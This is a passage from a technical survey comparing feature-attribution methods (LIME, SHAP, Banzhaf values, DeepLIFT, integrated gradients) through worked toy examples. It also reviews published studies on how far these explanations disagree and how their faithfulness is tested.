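The difference between LIME and SHAP becomes clear when three features interact. An AND model outputs 1 only if all three features are present, and an OR model outputs 1 if at least one is. In the AND model, a feature has an effect only when both of the others are present, so its LIME score is p², where p is the probability that a feature is present in a LIME sample. In the OR model, a feature has an effect only when both of the others are absent, so its score is (1 − p)².

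| | Kernel width | Each feature, AND | Each feature, OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, p = 0.5 | Very large | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LIME, p = 0.577 | 1.27 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| LIME, p = 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| LIME, p near 1 | Close to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP | – | 0.33 | 0.33 |

No single kernel width makes LIME match SHAP on both the AND model and the OR model. A width of 1.27 makes them match on the AND model, but LIME then gives each feature of the OR model only about half its Shapley value. With a narrow kernel, LIME's scores add up to almost 3 for the AND model and almost 0 for the OR model, although the output rises by 1 in both.

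The gap between LIME's and SHAP's scores widens as more features have to be present together. If a model outputs 1 when all k features are present and 0 otherwise, SHAP gives each feature 1/k. LIME gives each p^(k − 1), where p is the weighted fraction of its samples that include a given feature. With ten features and equally weighted samples, p is 1/2, so LIME's score is about 0.002 and SHAP's is 0.1.

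A low R², the share of variation that LIME's surrogate reproduces, is a sign that LIME's scores may differ from SHAP's. With equal weights, R² is 0.91 in the two-feature network and 0.43 in the AND model. If R² is exactly 1 over all masks, the model is additive and LIME's scores equal the Shapley values. A low R² doesn't prove that the scores differ, because strong interactions between pairs of features also lower it. When all interactions are between pairs, LIME with equal weights still matches SHAP.

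Covert and colleagues point out that if two players merge into one, the merged player's Banzhaf value is the sum of the two original values. Shapley values lack this property. Merging two of the AND model's three features gives the merged feature a Banzhaf value of ½, the sum of the original ¼ and ¼. Under SHAP, the merged feature also gets ½, but the two original values add up to ⅔. An analyst who wants to combine word scores into phrase scores might therefore prefer Banzhaf values, even though they do not add up to the prediction.

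### LIME with its default settings

Lin and colleagues calculated the difference between LIME's coefficients and Banzhaf values at what they took to be the package's default kernel widths, and found that it was close to zero for 10, 15, 20 and 25 features. They also showed numerically, but did not prove, that with a very narrow kernel LIME's coefficients approach the effects of leaving out single features.

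The formula for p explains the first result for tables. LIME's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, so each missing feature reduces the weight less in tables with more columns. If LIME used all masks equally often, p would be 0.52 with 10 columns and 0.51 with 25.

However, the calculation does not fully match what the package does. For text, Lin and colleagues used a squared width of 25 with distances between 0 and 1, which makes the kernel almost flat. The package uses its width of 25 with distances multiplied by 100, so its kernel is much narrower. The calculation also counts every mask once, while LIME draws some kinds of mask more often than others.

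In tables with four bins per column, each feature is on in only about a quarter of the samples, so p becomes 1/(1 + 3q), which is 0.27 for ten columns at the default width. LIME's scores are still weighted Banzhaf values, but they measure each feature's average effect when most other features are off.

For text, LIME first draws the number of words to delete, with every number equally likely. It therefore covers all values of p, as SHAP does, but unlike SHAP it weights them unequally. Texts that keep about half their words have more influence on the regression, because a word's presence varies most among them, and the kernel gives more weight to texts with few deletions. For a long text, the score is approximately an average of φᵢ(p) with weights proportional to p(1 − p) times the kernel weight.

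These differences are large enough to matter. The table shows the score of each feature when the model needs three features together:

| Version | Score of each of the three features | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| LIME for tables, ten columns, default width | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| LIME for long texts, very wide kernel | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| LIME for long texts, default width | 0.43 | 1.30 |
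| SHAP | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The LIME rows assume many samples and no penalty. In practice, the ridge penalty shrinks the scores, and the Lasso in the original version can set small ones to zero. If LIME keeps only K features, the others get no score, even if each has a small Shapley value. LIME's scores are therefore reliably close to Banzhaf values for a regression over all masks with a wide kernel, but not for the package as people normally run it.

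### DeepLIFT, gradients and integrated gradients

DeepLIFT is most closely related to the gradient methods. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues compared Rescale with gradient times input, integrated gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that also passes scores back through the layers. They proved conditions under which these methods are equal or approximate one another. Covert and colleagues summarise the result by describing all of them as modified versions of the backward pass that computes the gradient.

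For Rescale, the modification is small: its multiplier takes the place of each nonlinear unit's slope.

Rescale, gradient times input and integrated gradients give the same attributions in a ReLU network without biases when the reference is all zeros. Every unit then outputs zero at the reference, so a ReLU's Rescale multiplier is its output divided by its input, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. These are also the ReLU's slopes, so Rescale matches gradient times input. Multiplying the whole input by a positive number multiplies every unit's value by the same number, so no ReLU turns on or off along the straight line from zero to the input. The gradient is therefore constant along that line, and integrated gradients multiplies it by the input. Sarpong and Commey note that LRP also agrees with gradient times input in networks without biases.

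Removing the −1 from the two-feature network produces such a network:

ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) )

At (3, 1), the output is 2, and all these methods give scores of 3 and −1. SHAP gives 2.5 and −0.5, because x₂ still has no effect when it is added first. So agreement among several gradient methods is not evidence that their scores are close to Shapley values.

Most trained networks have biases, and users often choose references other than zero. Integrated gradients and Rescale still give the same attributions if no unit switches on or off between the reference and the input, since the network is linear in that region. Sarpong and Commey describe this as agreement in the limit of small input changes.

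For larger changes, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that Rescale is the same as applying integrated gradients to one layer at a time. Suppose a unit computes h(s), where s is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the inputs move in a straight line from their reference values to their actual values, the average slope of h is Δh/Δs. Integrated gradients then gives input i the score wᵢΔxᵢ × Δh/Δs, the same score Rescale gives it.

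Integrated gradients and Rescale differ because the values inside a network usually do not move in a straight line when the features do. In the second version of the two-feature network, the unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) stays at zero for the first third of the way to (3, 1), then rises. Integrated gradients averages gradients along the whole path, and the last ReLU is off for half of that path, so x₂ gets −0.5. Rescale uses only the endpoints, where the last ReLU's input and output have both risen by 1, so x₂ gets −1.

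DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give highly correlated scores in practice. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) quotes the conclusion of Ancona and colleagues that Rescale is "a good (and faster) approximation" of integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues also found an exception, according to *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023). DeepLIFT behaved erratically on networks that multiply their internal values, while integrated gradients still gave reasonable scores.

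How products are handled may explain this. If both factors move in a straight line from their reference values to their actual values, integrated gradients gives each factor its own change times the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. The rule for products in shap's TensorFlow version does the same, but software that uses the ordinary gradient can produce attributions that add up to far more or less than the required total.

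### When RevealCancel gives Shapley values

RevealCancel treats the inputs to a unit as two players, the group that pushes the unit up and the group that pushes it down. Its scores match the Shapley values of the features if each group contains only one feature, each feature reaches the unit by a single path, and nothing nonlinear follows the unit. The two-feature network meets these conditions, so RevealCancel and SHAP agree in every column of the first table. The minimum of two positive numbers, written as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), also meets them.

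A network can also contain several such units, as long as it only adds up their outputs. Shapley values are additive, so adding the scores from the separate units introduces no error.

DeepLIFT's scores can differ from SHAP's when two features push a unit in the same direction, because the rule splits credit proportionally within their group. They can also differ when one nonlinear unit feeds another, because the rule treats the average effects from the earlier unit as fixed amounts. Deep networks have many features in each group and many layers, so exact agreement with SHAP would be unusual.

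### When LIME, DeepLIFT and SHAP all agree

All three methods give the same numbers for a linear model if they use the same reference and LIME fits a constant term without a penalty. In a linear model, moving a feature from its reference value rᵢ to its actual value xᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), whatever values the other features have. LIME therefore gives this product with any kernel, DeepLIFT's Linear rule gives it directly, and SHAP gives it for every order of adding the features. For the house from the SHAP section, all three would give 60 for area and 20 for age if the average house were the reference.

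Even on a linear model, the methods can give different scores if they use different references. LIME for tables replaces a missing value with one from another bin, so its scores usually differ from those of SHAP with an average reference. SHAP with a background set matches DeepLIFT on a linear model if DeepLIFT's reference is the average of that set. On a nonlinear model, their scores can differ even with this reference.

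The methods also agree on sums of separate functions, such as g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), if a separate part of the network computes each one. These functions can be strongly nonlinear, as long as no feature's effect depends on another feature.

The next table compares the methods on five small models, with zeros as the reference:

| Model and input | LIME, width 0.6 | Rescale and integrated gradients | RevealCancel | SHAP and LIME with equal weights |
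|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − x₂ at (3, 1) | 6 and −1 | 6 and −1 | 6 and −1 | 6 and −1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1) | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) at (3, 1) | 2.20 and −0.80 | 3 and −1 | 2.50 and −0.50 | 2.50 and −0.50 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1) | 1.80 and 0.80 | 1.33 and 0.67 | 1.33 and 0.67 | 1.50 and 0.50 |

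Only the linear model gives the same scores in every column. The second model saturates, since either feature alone raises the output to its maximum. LIME with a narrow kernel mostly measures the effect of removing one feature while keeping the other, which is zero here. Its scores therefore add up to 0.40, although the output rises by 1. In the third model, both features are necessary to raise the output. The narrow-kernel scores now add up to more than the actual rise, while Rescale and integrated gradients attribute it only to the smaller input.

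In the last three rows, even methods that satisfy completeness disagree about how to divide the same total.

Changing the reference can affect the scores more than changing the method. Every method in the first table gives x₁ a positive score at (3, 1), but replacing the reference (0, 0) with (4, 0) makes the score negative, as an earlier section showed. Comparing LIME, DeepLIFT and SHAP in their default forms therefore mixes differences between the algorithms with differences in what they substitute for a missing feature.

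### Approximations over different neighbourhoods

In another account, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han and colleagues, 2022) describes an explanation as the simple function that best approximates the network over a neighbourhood of the input, which is a set of altered inputs with a probability for each. LIME and Kernel SHAP both use masks to create the altered inputs, but they weight the masks differently. For the gradient, the neighbourhood shrinks to the input itself.

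Each method is accurate in its own neighbourhood but may be inaccurate elsewhere. The table shows each explanation's predictions for the four masks of the original two-feature network at (3, 1). The gradient's predictions extend the slopes at (3, 1) in a straight line.

| | Neither | x₁ only | x₂ only | Both | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Gradient | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
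| LIME, very narrow kernel | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.25 | 1.75 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Every linear function of the mask has a maximum error of at least 0.25 here. LIME with equal weights achieves this minimum, but it is the only one of the four that gives the wrong output for the actual input.

Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any function of the chosen simple kind can achieve. Then every explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has a largest error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation's error is largest and use the straight line from the original input to that one as the new neighbourhood. The proof requires no assumptions about the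 form of the model.

The theorem is weaker than its name might suggest. The neighbourhood in the proof may contain only inputs that nobody cares about, and d is zero if the model is simple enough. The theorem also doesn't rank the methods. A user who wants to predict the effect of a tiny change can use the gradient, and one who wants the effect of removing a single feature can measure it directly or use LIME with a very narrow kernel. SHAP's approximation is exact for the full input and the reference, which suits someone who wants to divide the whole difference between their outputs among the features. But it can be wrong about the effect of removing one feature. In the two-feature network, removing x₂ raises the output from 1 to 2, while SHAP's scores imply a rise to only 1.5.

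## How far explanations of trained networks disagree

In a network with two features, one can calculate the cause of every difference between two attributions. For trained networks with many features, researchers usually start by measuring how similar the attributions are, and the result depends heavily on the measure.

### Measures of agreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement between two explanations. Of these, 24 said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable. Most compared which features ranked highest (21), their signs (19) and their order (18).

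The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four of them use only the k features with the largest scores, regardless of sign:

- Feature agreement is the share of the k features that appear in both lists.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
- Signed rank agreement is the share with the same position and the same sign.

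The other two measures compare how the methods rank any set of features the user chooses. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

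For example, two methods might explain a loan decision like this:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Debt | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Age | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Years in job | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Region | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both methods have income, debt and age as their top three features, so feature agreement is 1. Age has opposite signs in the two lists, so sign agreement is 2/3. Only age has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3, and because its signs differ, signed rank agreement is 0. Ranking all five features by the size of their scores gives a rank correlation of 0.9, and ranking them from most positive to most negative gives 0.7. Depending on the measure, these two explanations could be described as identical or completely different.

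### Tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They did not include DeepLIFT.

| Data | Features | Models | Predictions explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 7 columns | Neural network, logistic regression, two tree models | 1,482 |
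| German Credit | 20 columns | The same four types | 200 |
| AG News | Words | LSTM, a recurrent network | 7,600 |
| PASCAL VOC photographs | Patches or pixels | ResNet-18, a convolutional network | 1,449 |

On the COMPAS network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some predictions. Feature agreement was higher, but it was measured on the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has more features. Disagreement on the neural networks was similar to that on logistic regression, or stronger.

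On news texts, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6, while Kernel SHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4. The gradient methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or Kernel SHAP.

LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed best on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, feature agreement of 0.95 and signed rank agreement of 0.82. However, both methods scored patches taken from maps that outline whole objects, so most photographs probably had few features. The scores hardly changed after 50 altered images, which is consistent with having few features. The methods may not agree as well on a photograph divided into hundreds of patches. The gradient methods, which scored single pixels, agreed very little. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001.

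Sarpong and Commey cite this study for a median rank correlation below 0.5, but its text gives no such overall figure. The results vary too much between data types for one number to describe them well.

### DeepLIFT and SHAP on text classifiers

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared DeepLIFT with LIME, integrated gradients, Deep SHAP and Grad-SHAP, the paper's name for expected gradients. It also compared them with rankings of tokens by the networks' attention weights. The networks were a BiLSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. In two of the five tasks, the networks judged whether a film review was positive. The other three tasks involved pairs of texts, such as judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

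They explained 500 texts per task and measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of token pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The table shows averages over the five tasks, calculated from their results:

| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| LIME and Deep SHAP | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.17 |
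| DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.82 | 0.48 |

A value of 0.08 means that two methods put 54% of the token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for random ordering. The attention weights agreed with the other methods about equally poorly on both networks, at 0.18 and 0.17. For the BiLSTM, agreement was much higher on film reviews than on pairs of texts. Agreement between LIME and DeepLIFT was 0.59 on long reviews but only 0.17 on one sentence-pair task.

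These figures partly reflect the measure, because Kendall's correlation counts every pair of tokens equally and most tokens in a text have little effect on the prediction. Suppose two methods choose the same top five words in a 40-word text, in the same order, and rank the other 35 at random. Their correlation would average only 0.24.

For DistilBERT, some agreement values are too low for this explanation. In a 20-word sentence, agreement on just the top word would give an average of 0.10, but LIME and DeepLIFT reached only 0.06 on single sentences from reviews. The software may be partly responsible, because Neely and colleagues used Captum, whose DeepLIFT code has had trouble with transformers (described in an earlier section). But agreement between LIME and integrated gradients, which do not use that code, also fell by more than half.

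### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies find higher agreement when they average the scores over many predictions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT and Grad-SHAP on a network that detects arousals in sleep recordings. The two methods' average scores ranked the input channels almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93 and the same top three channels. The methods agreed less on how the relevance of the minor channels changed over time.

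LIME and SHAP disagreed more in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which ranks features for predicting credit risk. Eight features were in both methods' top ten, but LIME's most important feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Kendall's correlation between their rankings of the eight shared features was 0.43, which is not statistically significant with so few features.

Agreement may also depend on how clearly defined a category is. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) applied LIME, SHAP and three other methods to a transformer that sorts medical abstracts into five categories. They compared each method's 20 top tokens using the Jaccard index, the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The methods agreed strongly in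 well-defined categories, where the model was also accurate, and much less in ambiguous ones. This suggests that disagreement could be a sign of unreliable predictions, although five categories are limited evidence for a pattern.

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that, for relational database networks, agreement between methods depended more on the task than on the type of network. Agreement was high for most methods when the network predicted a quantity. Neely and colleagues found that both the task and the network had large effects, so neither alone seems to predict how well methods will agree.

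### Definitions, settings and noise

Some of the measured disagreement exists because the methods compute different quantities. Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by how far each feature has moved.

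Even a linear model can produce this pattern, as the earlier house-price model, 50 + 3 × area − 2 × age, shows. For a 5-year-old house of 85 square metres, the gradient is 3 for area and −2 for age. The contributions relative to the average house (80 square metres, 20 years old) are 15 for area and 30 for age. Both attributions are correct, although they rank the features differently and give age opposite signs.

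Mismatched settings can cause disagreement even between two runs of the same method. LIME usually explains a probability and DeepLIFT a logit, so a comparison of their usual forms mixes two outputs. Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 3 at the reference and three features add 4, −3 and −8 to it:

| Output explained | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values for the logit | 4 | −3 | −8 |
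| SHAP values for the probability | 0.15 | −0.24 | −0.84 |

Feature 1 matters more than feature 2 for the logit but less for the probability. The probability is already 0.95 at the reference, so feature 1 can raise it by at most 0.05 unless another feature has lowered it first.

The choice of reference input can matter just as much. Sarpong and Commey report that Sturmfels and co-authors used integrated gradients to explain the same prediction twice, once with zero as the reference and once with the mean input. The two attributions could differ in sign for most features.

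Sampling noise is easier to isolate, because a user can repeat a method without changing anything else. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) did this for LIME on a random forest and found a rank correlation of 0.944 between repeated runs. A correlation of 0.94 between LIME and another method on that model would therefore not be evidence that the methods differ. Comparing two estimators of the same Shapley values is a similar check. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* reports that two such estimators often agreed perfectly on the top columns, but not on every task.

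Krishna and colleagues largely ruled out sampling noise by adding samples until the scores stabilized. For COMPAS, they ran Kernel SHAP on all 128 masks, which gives exact Shapley values. Most of the disagreement they measured must therefore come from the methods' definitions and settings.

Noise and settings may have contributed more to the disagreement in the study by Neely and colleagues. They left pairs such as DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP out of their averages because the algorithms are so similar, but that similarity makes the pairs a useful control. With one shared reference and enough samples, the two methods in each pair should give the same scores. Their correlations on DistilBERT were about 0.5, which suggests that the references differed, there were too few samples, or the software introduced errors. The same problems would also lower agreement between dissimilar methods.

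### How practitioners settle disagreements

Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

In a separate online study, 25 participants, about half from universities and half from companies, each saw five pairs of explanations for predictions of the COMPAS network. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers chose the prediction on which each pair of methods had its highest rank correlation. Even so, participants said in 68% of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

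Participants who saw a disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7%. In 38% of cases, they answered "it depends". Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tables (23%).

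The participants knew which method had produced each explanation, so their preference for Kernel SHAP may reflect its reputation. Choosing by intuition is also risky when the goal is to find out whether a model has learned something unexpected, because the explanation that looks wrong to the user may be the one that reveals the model's fault.

Fourteen participants said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's summary reports that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution, but that is only 12 people.

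### When methods agree for the wrong reason

*XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP on tree models and argues that a result they agree on is less likely to be an artefact of one technique, although it may still be wrong. This argument is reasonable for errors that the methods make independently, such as sampling noise. But Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP both calculate Shapley values, so their agreement mainly confirms that the calculation worked.

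Methods can also share a false assumption. LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on artificial inputs, which lets the modified models mentioned earlier hide a sensitive feature from both methods. An auditor of such a model would see two explanations that agree and look harmless. Neely and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Camburu and colleagues in which LIME and SHAP both tended to give the highest score to a word that contributed nothing. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale also share a weakness in how they treat a minimum.

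Low agreement between methods is equally poor evidence that a method is bad. Some researchers argued that attention weights are not explanations because they correlate weakly with other methods, and others presented higher correlations as an improvement. Neely and colleagues reject both arguments. A ranking captures only a small part of what a network does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together create a contradiction, it is unclear which should rank first.

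### Averaging, training for agreement and full reporting

When explanations disagree, one option is to average them. This reduces independent noise, but an average of scores with different definitions is hard to interpret. For the 5-year-old house, averaging the gradient of −2 with the contribution of 30 would give age a score of 14, which is neither a slope nor a contribution. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* tested the idea that SHAP and LIME agree and are therefore more robust together. The results supported this idea for the choice of top ten features, but not for their order.

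In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) train a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same table, explain each with a method suited to it (DeepLIFT for the network), and average the scores. A feature's mean score shrinks towards zero when the models disagree about its sign. They judge an explanation by whether its ranking of features stays similar when the input changes slightly, and they call their results preliminary. The average may help show which features are informative in the data, but it does not describe how any one model reached its prediction. Stability is also a limited test, because a method that always returned the same ranking would get a perfect score.

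Another approach, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train the network for agreement between its explainers as well as for accuracy, with a setting for how much agreement counts. The explanations could become more useful if this training made the network simpler, because the methods give the same results on linear models when their references match. But once a network has been trained to make two methods agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence for either.

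*GRANITE* (2026) searches for regions of the input space where explanations agree, without changing the model. It attributes disagreement to how methods replace absent features and how they count interactions. Even in regions without interactions, marginal and conditional values can differ when the features are correlated.

Sarpong and Commey propose that studies report their settings in full. Their checklist has ten items in three groups:

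| Group | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | Model and output explained; what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed; reference or background set |
| The method | Value function or distribution of altered inputs; path or sampling design; properties that the method satisfies; number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty |
| The evidence | A check that the scores depend on the trained model; a measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known failures that may apply |

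They also suggest four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and references.
3. Estimate the sampling error of each method by comparing it with a much larger run.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three steps have not explained it.

Sarpong and Commey propose the checklist and illustrate it with two short examples. Reporting the settings would let a reader see when a comparison mixes a logit with a probability or uses two different references, though it cannot make two methods agree.

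The four steps do not cover every difference in how the methods are defined. LIME and Kernel SHAP can pass the first three steps and still differ because they weight the masks differently. The user would then have to decide which weighting suits the question.

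## How explanations are tested for faithfulness

Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the network's behaviour, for example by removing the highest-scoring features and measuring how far the output falls. Comparing explanations only with each other cannot show which of them, if any, is right. Deng and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed that any faithfulness test is objective, and that different tests often lead to very different conclusions. Nobody knows the correct scores for a trained network, so each test needs a substitute for them, and the choice of substitute can determine which method ranks highest.

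### Deleting the highest-scoring features

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced an early deletion test in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*. They altered regions of photographs in the order given by a heat map and found that layer-wise relevance propagation did better than gradients or deconvolutional networks.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed a version of the test for handwritten digits in 2017. Their network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. To turn an 8 into a 3, they subtracted each pixel's score for "3" from its score for "8" and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). They then measured how far the log-odds moved from 8 towards 3, calculated as the change in the difference between the two logits.

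On 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than the other backward methods did. Integrated gradients gave about the same result with 5 steps as with 10, so more steps would probably not have helped. Guided backpropagation did badly, perhaps because it discards the negative signals that distinguish one digit from another.

Lundberg and Lee reused the network and the task to compare LIME, SHAP and two versions of DeepLIFT, the one from 2016 and the newer one with RevealCancel. They erased 20% of the pixels in 20 random images and reported that methods closer to Shapley values did better. Apart from the small number of images, two details limit this result:

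- LIME did not run in its usual form. Lundberg and Lee made every pixel of the digit a separate feature, where the package would have used patches, and gave both LIME and Kernel SHAP 50,000 samples.
- The methods explained different quantities. DeepLIFT explained the logits, while LIME and SHAP explained the model's final output. This probably helped DeepLIFT, because the test measures a difference between logits.

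Deletion tests also favour methods that define importance by deletion. For example, suppose a model outputs min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.2x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the reference is all zeros. Either x₁ or x₂ alone is enough to bring the first term to its maximum of 1.

| Scores | x₁, x₂, x₃ | Fall after deleting the top feature | Fall after deleting the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of leaving each feature out (LIME with a very narrow kernel) | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
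| SHAP | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |

Leaving features out one at a time performs best by definition when the test deletes one feature, because it finds the single deletion with the largest effect. SHAP performs best when the test deletes two. Neither result shows that one method's scores describe the model better.

The replacement value matters just as much. In the two-feature network at (3, 1), SHAP with a reference of zeros gives x₁ a positive score, which agrees with a test that replaces x₁ with 0 but contradicts one that replaces it with 4. The digit test erases pixels by turning them black, which was also DeepLIFT's reference. Deletion can also produce inputs unlike the training data, and the output may fall because of that difference.

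These digit results are now mainly of historical interest. Recent work on SHAP estimators, described earlier, instead measures how far the estimates are from exact Shapley values. This checks the calculation better, but assumes that Shapley values are the right target.

### Retraining after removal

A network trained on images with missing pixels should not find such images strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, known as ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

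1. Score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after the removal of random pixels.

If the scores identified the informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does after random removal, but for many popular methods it did not. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, two of the methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, beat random removal. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than random. The result for integrated gradients is also discouraging for DeepLIFT, whose Rescale rule often gives similar scores, but it is only indirect evidence.

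However, ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the one that produced the scores. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and the original network uses only x₁. A correct attribution gives x₁ all the credit. After x₁ is removed, the retrained network can use x₂ and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution looks useless. ROAR therefore measures which features carry information that the others can't replace, and these may differ from the features the original network used.

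The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a method gives high scores to exactly the pixels of a handwritten 3, replacing them with grey leaves a grey 3, which the new network can learn to recognise. A precise explanation could therefore score worse than random removal.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation, because it trains a new network for each method at each share of removed pixels. The more recent comparisons of LIME, DeepLIFT and SHAP described below measure infidelity and stability instead.

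### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone replaces the trained weights with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they randomised a network's layers one after another, from the last to the first, and compared each new explanation with the original. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, with more than 95% accuracy on the training data. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

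The plain gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to score regions of an image. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when the network's weights were random. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any network.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the last layers were randomised, but a viewer could still recognise the bird in the picture after several more blocks were randomised.

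For example, suppose a digit covers 150 of 784 pixels and the rest are black. A method that multiplies by each pixel's distance from a black reference gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the weights are. If two maps have random scores on the digit itself, the rank correlation of their absolute values is still about 0.985, because both maps score the black pixels zero. The correlation of the signed scores averages zero.

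Adebayo and colleagues mainly tested gradient methods, but the same reasoning applies to DeepLIFT and SHAP with a black reference. A recognisable object in the image is therefore not evidence that these methods are unaffected by the network, or that they identify what it uses.

Sixt and colleagues tested DeepLIFT and other methods that change the rules of the backward pass. They used 200 images and three networks, including the large image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. When they randomized the later layers, most of the methods, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, produced almost the same maps as before. DeepLIFT was the only one of these methods whose maps changed as they should.

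The researchers also used each method to explain two different classes for the same image. The failing methods gave nearly identical maps for both classes, so those maps cannot explain why the network chose one class over the other. Their structural similarity was close to 1, the value for identical images, while the other methods' maps had similarities between 0.4 and 0.8.

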